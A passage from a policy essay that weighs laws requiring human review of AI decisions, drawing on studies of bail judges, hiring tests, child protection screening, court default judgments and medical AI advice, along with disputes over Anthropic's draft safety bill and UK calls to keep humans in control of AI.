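Professionals also know things that developers do not. Khan reports that unions and professional associations defend override rights by arguing that frontline workers have instincts that go beyond a system's data. A nurse may notice that an alarming reading comes from a loose sensor. The Utah medical board, which objected to that state's autonomous prescribing pilot, presumably knows a lot about how prescriptions go wrong. This is a good reason to consult such people and to let them stop a system, but a weaker reason to require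 their approval in every case, since most cases do not require this special knowledge.

AI companies are also a small, rich group of producers. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). An Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million of that on a campaign to overhaul car insurance, so driverless cars accounted for a small part of the total at most.

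A bill drafted by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, caused a larger dispute in October. The bill concerns dangerous models rather than human roles, but it raises the same suspicion about who benefits. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state AI laws and let AI companies pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

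Anthropic's draft bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Critics of the draft therefore saw licensing as a missing safeguard, whereas critics of mandates see it as protection for insiders. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, praised the draft's provisions on security but argued that the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. The draft could also have frozen weak oversight in place because, as Hashim objected, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

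Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and rejects it. Cimino did promise to rewrite the wording on state laws. AI companies also do not always want the same thing. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, they disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

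### Telling protection from precaution

Nearly everyone in these disputes has something to gain, so it is better to judge a rule by its text than by its supporters' motives. One useful test is whether the rule requires an outcome or a headcount. Yandle complained that regulators had made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. The Washington bill would have let an agency set a ratio of remote operators to driverless cars. A limit on how long a stranded car may wait for help would serve much the same purpose and let the company work out how many people that takes.

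Requiring a set number of people is sometimes better than regulating outcomes. If the danger is a rare disaster, regulators cannot wait for outcome data, and if the purpose is to give someone a hearing, being heard by a person is itself the outcome. Supporters of a headcount rule should be able to say which of these reasons applies.

It also matters who may fill the role. Many people could meet Colorado's requirements for a reviewer. A rule that accepts only members of one profession should be backed by evidence that other trained people do the job worse. Research on nurse practitioners shows that such evidence can be hard to find.

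Liability rules can also suggest whether a mandate protects incumbents. Khan describes a California bill (AB 2575) that would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That is fair to workers who had no real control over the system. But if the law gives workers the final say and also removes their liability, it does more to protect their jobs than to protect patients.

Finally, supporters can say what would change their minds. Objections about safety should weaken as a technology's safety record improves, but objections about lost jobs will not. Money for displaced workers addresses those losses more directly than a ban does. The Washington bill made a modest attempt at this by
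 reserving a quarter of the fee revenue left after the programme's own costs for retraining displaced drivers during the first three years. At 7.5 cents a mile, 800 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would raise $3 million, of which at most $750,000 would go to retraining.

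## The case for keeping humans in required roles

The four main arguments for human-role mandates could hold even if AI systems were more accurate than people on average. They concern people's influence over institutions, accountability for decisions, the dignity of the person being judged, and the danger of one mistake repeated across millions of cases. Each argument favours a different kind of mandate, and none gives much support to requiring simple human review.

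### Influence over institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people's work and consent. Some of the influence this gives people is explicit, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest is implicit, as when a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, or when soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The closest example is a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income, needs little from its citizens, and can buy the loyalty of its elites and army.

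If AI systems take over the work, institutions lose one reason to serve people, which is that they need people's labour. People's explicit means of influence weaken too, because a strike has no force when software can replace the strikers. Where an institution already profits from something harmful, such as addictive media, AI will help it do so more effectively. The loss of economic influence also reduces people's political influence. Companies that grow rich on AI labour can spend the money on lobbying, and a state that supports jobless citizens out of taxes on AI profits gains leverage over them. In the worst case, people can no longer secure even basic necessities. This process, called gradual disempowerment, can happen even if no AI system disobeys its owner and no single replacement is a mistake. For example, each replacement might make a benefits office faster and fairer.

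A firm that foresaw all this could do little about it alone. Suppose two insurers can each process a claim for $20 with staff or $12 with software. If one keeps its staff, it must charge more or earn less, and it will lose business to the other. States face similar pressure from rivals' armies and economies. A mandate solves the problem within a country because it binds every firm there, but it doesn't bind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up as those whose people have the least power. They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, but expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to avoid it.

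Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario each change makes the next one worse, yet hardly anyone organises to stop it. History suggests that people do resist, as Massachusetts drivers recently did when they defeated the state's driverless-car plan. But those drivers still had work that mattered and votes that a governor wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective as states depend less on human cooperation and get better at predicting unrest.

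A mandate is also a weak substitute for real dependence. A government without oil has to rely on taxpayers, but one that needs clerks only because a statute requires them can repeal the statute. At best, a mandate delays people's loss of influence over the state, and the value of that delay depends on how likely and how permanent the loss would be. The argument is strongest for reserving jobs in which a person's refusal can stop the state, such as those of soldiers, police officers and judges. Requiring a person to approve insurance claims preserves very little of this influence.

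### Someone to answer for the decision

Nobody can discipline or sue software that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. If a person must make the decision, the family has someone to hold responsible, and that person has a reason to be careful.

A person in a required role may be blamed for something they didn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such workers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human operator, the worker absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

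One of her cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The city's police chief nevertheless said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. But people are bad at the job she was given, which was to watch a machine that usually worked and take over without warning.

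Rules can build in this kind of blame. Under the aviation standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. Crootof and colleagues give a military example. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after a confusing touch-screen system led the crew to transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

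Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public.

Accountability is therefore a good argument for mandates that give the reviewer real control. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, offers three tests: whether people can control the system in practice, whether they have the authority to act on their own judgement, and whether the person affected can contest the result. Colorado's rules on training, evidence and authority partly meet these tests. But someone can answer for a system without reviewing each case. A law could make a named executive responsible for its overall error rate, or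 make the developer pay for the harm it causes. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that large AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. A mandate that puts responsibility on a junior reviewer moves it even further from the people who could fix the software.

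### How a reviewer can excuse a bad system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the most damaging criticism of these mandates. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents and found that policymakers often invoke rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects them. In his reading, most research shows that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

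Green argues that an ineffective reviewer is worse than none. Because the law treats the reviewer as a safeguard, an agency can adopt a tool that the public would otherwise reject. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who signed off.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court called the program "merely one tool available to a court" (quoted by Crootof and colleagues) and said judges were free to reject parts of its assessment. That freedom helped make the program acceptable, but it protects few defendants if judges mostly defer to the score. Human oversight still appeals to legislators, and Spatola writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming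 the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

Green thinks that governments should not use an untrustworthy algorithm at all, whether it decides alone or a human reviews its decisions. Under his proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to publish its reasons, along with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win approval in a public, democratic review. This would catch bad systems earlier than a reviewer could. It would also delay good ones, much as drug approval does, although the delay would come once for each tool rather than once for each case.

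A defender of mandates can accept much of Green's objection and ask for better mandates. The objection is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. How far it applies to more demanding review depends on how many errors the reviewers correct.

### Being judged by a person

Some people believe that a government or employer owes a person a human judgement even if a machine would judge more accurately. Crootof and colleagues report that some Europeans regard having a human in the loop as a fundamental right. On this view, letting a machine make a serious decision about someone reduces that person to a collection of data. A human decision-maker can listen to the person's account and give reasons that they can accept or challenge.

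A related argument is about fairness. Green notes that judges, teachers and welfare workers must treat everyone by the same rules and yet respond to each person's circumstances, and that there is no objectively correct balance between the two. An algorithm cannot depart from its rules in cases its designers did not foresee. He cites Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision depends on ethics and context. Unlike the dignity argument, this one assumes that algorithms cannot adapt to unusual cases. That was easier to defend when government algorithms were mostly simple scoring formulas, since current AI models can read a claimant's letter and respond to what is unusual in it.

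Legal scholars disagree about how far to take the case for requiring humans. Tal Zarsky has called the idea that automated decisions violate dignity "neo-Luddite", and Aziz Huq opposes a general right to a human decision. A 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from elsewhere. A legislature that cares about legitimacy might therefore achieve more by regulating the data than by requiring a human role.

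Requiring human judgement to protect everyone's dignity can leave some people worse off. Suppose software would wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 valid benefit claims, and officials would wrongly refuse 40. A mandate would give all 1,000 claimants a human judgement, but 20 more of them would lose money they were entitled to. Many would rather have the money. Colorado's approach avoids forcing that choice on them by offering human review on request after an adverse decision.

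The dignity argument supports giving people a hearing with someone who has the power to decide, but not requiring a back-office reviewer whom they never meet. Under California's SB 947, a dismissed worker receives a written notice but no right to a conversation, so the law does little for dignity. The argument also does not apply to tasks in which nobody is being judged, such as reading a scan or driving a truck.

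### One mistake repeated across many cases

Human caseworkers make different mistakes, such as being too strict or careless, so a person whom one treats badly may do better with another. But if a single AI model handles every case, a fault in it affects everyone in the same position at once. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that AI harms can occur very quickly and on a huge scale.

The difference can be large even when the average number of errors is the same. Let each of *N* cases have a probability *p* of error, and let *ρ* be the correlation between errors in any two cases. The average number of errors is *N* × *p*, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from that average, is

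√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)).

An agency that handles a million cases a year with a 1 percent error rate will average 10,000 errors a year. The standard deviation is about 100 if the errors are independent, but nearly 10,000 if the correlation between any two is just 0.01. The agency can plan for 10,000 errors a year, but it is much harder to prepare for a year with 40,000.

Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to seize their wages and tax refunds when they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers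 helped, and 44 percent is still a very high error rate. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

Critics can reply that human errors are correlated too, because officials follow the same manual and often share the same prejudices. A uniform software fault is also easier to fix than inconsistency among thousands of caseworkers, because one update can correct it everywhere. And a reviewer who starts from the model's answer may repeat its mistake, leaving the errors correlated.

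This argument supports independent evaluation, like that in Washington's school discipline bill, but rarely requires evaluating every case. If a fault affects 1 percent of cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At MIDAS's error rate, a random sample of ten files would have contained nine false accusations on average. Rare faults require much larger samples. Checkers would need about 300,000 files to have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one case in 100,000. Using several different models would also reduce the correlation between errors, without human review.

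### The call to keep humans in control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails:

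- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham mainly worries that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

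The announcement does not require a person in every decision. A hospital could let software triage patients without approval and still satisfy the first guardrail, as long as staff could tell when it was failing and switch it off. A bank could have an employee sign every loan file and still not satisfy the guardrail, because nobody there understood the model. Burnham's principle much more directly supports requiring AI companies to have a person approve each major step in building a more capable system.

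Case-by-case mandates may still matter for control in the long run. A briefing by the House of Lords Library describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising appropriate oversight of AI systems. One cause could be what Crootof and colleagues call "skill fade", the decline in people's abilities once a machine does the work. Nurses who have not triaged a patient for years may not notice when the software is wrong, and their power to switch it off would then be of little use. Requiring staff to handle, say, one case in twenty without AI would help preserve those skills and cost much less than having them review every case.

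## Does a human reviewer make the decision better or worse?

Green's criticism of human oversight and legislators' faith in it both depend on how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce. Psychologists began studying a similar question long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, with a simple statistical formula's. The formula did at least as well in nearly every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts often did as well as the formula, but clearly better in at most 16 percent of the studies.

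Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he always does, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Whether overrides help overall depends on how often people are right when they think they know something important that the formula leaves out.

### A hundred experiments with people and AI

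Meehl's studies set people against formulas, whereas a mandate usually makes them work together and gives the person the last word. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on such pairs, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments yielded 370 results, which the researchers put on a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

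*g* = (average score of the pairs − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pairs scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
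| The same, where the AI was the stronger partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were the stronger partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Supporters of a mandate can cite the first row, and critics can cite the second. Which row applies depends on what an office would do without the mandate. Comparison with the better partner is a demanding standard because an office has to know in advance whether the human or the AI performs better, but it can find out by testing both before it changes anything.

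One group of experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI system, which was four points worse than the system alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the system, which was better than either people or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system.

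Simple arithmetic gives another reason why a stronger AI system is harder to improve on. Let *a* be the share of yes-or-no cases that the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The accuracy of the pair is

*a* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*,

which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Take a reviewer who overturns 1 percent of the correct answers. If the system is right 73 percent of the time, this reviewer comes out ahead by catching 3 percent of its errors. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the reviewer has to catch more than 99 percent of them.

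The kind of task also made a difference. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose among fixed options (−0.27). Most human-role mandates concern choices of this kind, such as whether to approve a claim. Pairs did slightly better when they produced text or images (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

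Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate the leading language models, many used simple classifiers, and their results varied enormously. The −0.23 figure is therefore not a sound estimate for a system bought in 2026. The finding about relative strength is more likely to last, since it partly follows from the arithmetic. As AI systems improve, people will be the weaker partner in more tasks.

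### Judges, hiring managers and hurricane forecasters

Laboratory volunteers have less experience and less at stake than professionals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm used facts such as age and prior arrests to recommend releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

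It is hard to measure whether these overrides helped, because a court can see whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. The algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judges detained, so researchers cannot directly count how many of them would have missed a hearing or been arrested. Researchers also cannot assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judges may have had good reasons for detaining them.

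Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more of them than others. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who then missed court or were arrested. They fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate what share of the whole group would have missed court or been arrested if everyone had been released.

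The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores to find how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates skill at predicting behaviour from a preference for leniency. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

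About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 extra missed hearings and new offences a year. An estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. The estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone.

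The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. This was not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and did not differ from them in experience or political affiliation, but they were less likely to be former police officers.

The results depend on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and made best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more serious limitation is that the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing lasting less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out.

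*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The study measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent several weeks of that in paid training.

The hiring test lengthened workers' stays, but much less where managers often overruled it. At a location where managers made exceptions at the average rate, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a higher-scoring green one, the test lengthened stays by about 26 percent. At a location one standard deviation above that rate, the gain was about 9 percent. When managers hired a red applicant first and a higher-scoring one from the same pool in a later month, the higher-scoring workers stayed 12 to 14 percent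 longer.

Some of these exceptions may not have been real choices. Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. The researchers adjusted for local labour markets and the mix of applicants, which reduces but does not remove this problem. Their study shows that managers who made fewer exceptions made better hires, but it cannot show that banning exceptions would be best.

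Hurricane forecasting avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because every storm's actual path can be observed. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The centre's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025, so the official track is a human judgement made with AI's help. The comparison covers only one season, and forecasters may not always have had the model's latest run in time.

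### Where human judgement helped

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reached the opposite conclusion from the bail study. In the trial, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a judge received a risk score in randomly selected bail hearings. The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the score than without it. Automatically following the score's recommendations, or using a large language model, would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

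The result differs from the other city's partly because the researchers made different comparisons. In the Dane County hearings where the judge did not see the score, the scoring system would have recommended cash bail in more than 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent. Many of the system's errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a badly chosen cut-off could not count against their algorithm. Their method tests how well the algorithm ranks people by risk, whereas the Dane County comparison tests the recommendations a court would receive. A human reviewer can be useful just because the cut-off was set in the wrong place, though moving the cut-off would be cheaper.

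Stronger evidence for keeping people in charge comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2026), a child protection trial in a Colorado county with 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possibly abused or neglected. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and chose about 30 percent. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's chance of entering foster care within two years.

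Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not simply investigate more children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history, which workers otherwise had to piece together from several databases. Their notes suggest that the summary let them concentrate on what had changed. The algorithm had no access to the new allegation, so a child with no history might get a low score even when a caller had clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate.

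Human oversight also reduced disparities. Grimon and Mills estimate that an algorithm deciding alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm. Teams that had the score kept these gaps smaller than the algorithm alone would have. Using the score also reduced a disparity in the workers' own decisions. Workers without it investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other children, while those who had it investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores. The size of that change is uncertain because Black children made up only about 4 percent of the sample.

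The trial directly shows that workers with the score did better than workers without it. The comparison with the algorithm alone comes from a simulation, because the law did not allow the algorithm to make the decision. The researchers assumed that it would select the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and that the other children would be no worse off for not being selected. Even with this assumption, which favors the algorithm, workers with the score did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The algorithm was also weaker than a current system could be, because it did not read the caller's allegation, as a language model now could.

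Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court may rule for the creditor by default. They checked 188 of these judgments from Los Angeles and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether. They then asked 66 law students to check cases against seven legal requirements, with or without an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1.

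Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone 93 percent, and students with the assistant 94 percent. The students who had help were also about a quarter faster. They were more accurate than both the unaided students and the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but their advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant.

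Even a real advantage of one point would take many hours of work to gain. At the students' pace, a person using the assistant needs a little over four minutes per case, or roughly 2,100 hours a year for the 30,000 requests that the Los Angeles court may receive. Those hours would prevent about 2,100 mistaken findings, or about one per hour. An hour seems well spent when a mistake can lead to someone losing part of their wages, but less so when the mistake concerns an old address that the creditor can correct.

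### Automation bias, noisy overrides and private information

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It does the most harm when the person would have got the case right without the machine. Worledge and colleagues found some automation bias on most of the requirements, although the students caught most of the assistant's errors. The bias is likely to be a bigger problem where errors are rare. Someone who approves 50 files a day from a system that is right 99 percent of the time will see one error every two days on average, and may stop looking for them.

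People also ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks that included detecting skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI system was right and the person had first disagreed with it, the person adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on judges and found that they often override risk scores, but found no evidence that they rely on them too much. Legislators who worry only about rubber-stamping therefore overlook another likely failure, which is that reviewers will reject correct advice.

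Many overrides are noisy, meaning they depend on things that have little to do with the right answer. The weaker bail judges detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant in their caseload was arrested for a serious violent crime. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an even clearer sign of noise from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate judges' decisions followed their usual practice more consistently than they did and reduced crime more.

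Social discomfort can also make human review less reliable. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written statements and verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the more people departed from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. Their changes either made the results worse or made no difference. The researchers suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to call someone a liar. A reviewer of fraud accusations might feel the same reluctance, which would protect some innocent people and let some fraud through.

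Overrides work best when people have relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the stronger bail judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to characteristics such as race. Access to additional facts also explains much of the success in Colorado. But an office can often give the same facts to the software, and when an AI model reads the whole file, the reviewer has fewer facts that the model lacks. The remaining ones are those nobody writes down, such as how a child behaves during a home visit, and a reviewer who works only from the file lacks those too.

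### Arrangements that do better

One remedy is to keep the person from seeing the AI system's answer before judging the case. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI system's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

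The improvement came from cases in which the AI system was right and the first person was wrong. The second person sided with the system in 71 percent of those cases, about twice as often as people changed their minds after seeing its advice. The arrangement was worse at catching the system's errors. When the system was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the system's answer only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who saw the advice kept their correct answer 80 percent of the time. The gains outweighed the losses because the system was right in 77 percent of cases overall.

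This method too has a limit. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI system is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the arrangement is

*a* × (1 − (1 − *h*)²) + (1 − *a*) × *h*².

When the system is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong, but when the system is wrong, both people must be right to correct it. If each person is right 80 percent of the time, the arrangement is more accurate than the AI system alone only when the system is right less than about 94 percent of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because people and AI systems tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. The arrangement also takes more labour than having one person decide, because 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person.

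These results favour laws that require independent evidence, such as Washington's school discipline bill, over California's SB 947, which lets a reviewer corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used. Colorado's rule that the reviewer must work without AI keeps the review partly independent, though the reviewer may already know the original result.

An office can also choose its reviewers by their record. If only the judges who beat the algorithm could override it, decisions would still draw on their private information, and most of the noise would disappear. But the bail data were too noisy to identify those judges reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A simpler option is to limit how many exceptions each person may make, so that people save them for the cases they feel surest about. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work in which such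 a cap is sometimes a firm's best policy. Some bills would instead give workers an unlimited right to override.

The Los Angeles assistant instead linked each recommendation to the relevant passage in the court file. It saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for a fact. A reviewer can check a date against a highlighted line in seconds. Being able to check the evidence may help reviewers more than general explanations, which made no difference in the pooled experiments.

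### Is accuracy the right test?

These studies all measure success by an outcome that could be recorded, which may not be the outcome that matters. Bail suits this kind of research because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A judge passing sentence may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a sentence that looks mistaken as a prediction may still be correct. Even for bail, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend on where the police look.

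In Colorado the algorithm predicted which children would enter foster care, but the social workers needed to know which children an investigation would help. Even a very accurate prediction of foster care can be a poor guide to where to send investigators, because a family with a long history of reports may gain nothing from another visit.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A court that cares more about avoiding needless detention than about preventing missed hearings may prefer a judge who makes more errors in total but detains fewer people needlessly. To check whether different goals explained the results, Angelova and colleagues tried counting only violent offences and weighting offences by their cost to society. The large majority of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who beat it on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges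 in that court were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

Error rates can't settle whether a mandate meant to give someone a hearing is justified, but they show how much harm it causes. A legislature could reasonably accept a few hundred more missed court dates and offences a year so that a person decides each defendant's freedom. But the judges in that city usually decided before the defendant appeared, so the public bore that harm for a human decision that gave defendants very little of a hearing.

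Averages are also a poor guide to rare, large failures. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in ordinary weeks might still be worth having if they would notice a fault like the one in Michigan's fraud system. None of these studies tested whether reviewers would notice such a fault. An agency could test this cheaply by slipping files with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work, including the same error in many files at once, and recording how many they catch and how long they take to report the problem.

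## What mandated review and delay cost patients and researchers

Critics who believe mandates cause deaths that go uncounted in medicine have to show that AI does better than the care patients would otherwise get, that people would use it if the law let them, and that a mandate stops them. There is now good evidence that AI systems give sound medical advice in tests. The evidence that mandates keep this advice from patients is much weaker, partly because so many doctors and patients already use it.

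### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers expanded in mid-2026, is the most thorough test so far. They built 100 cases in ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, from clearly harmful to clearly needed. An AI system could fail by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needed. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

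Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The rates were lowest for tools built for clinicians, which search medical literature before they answer. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

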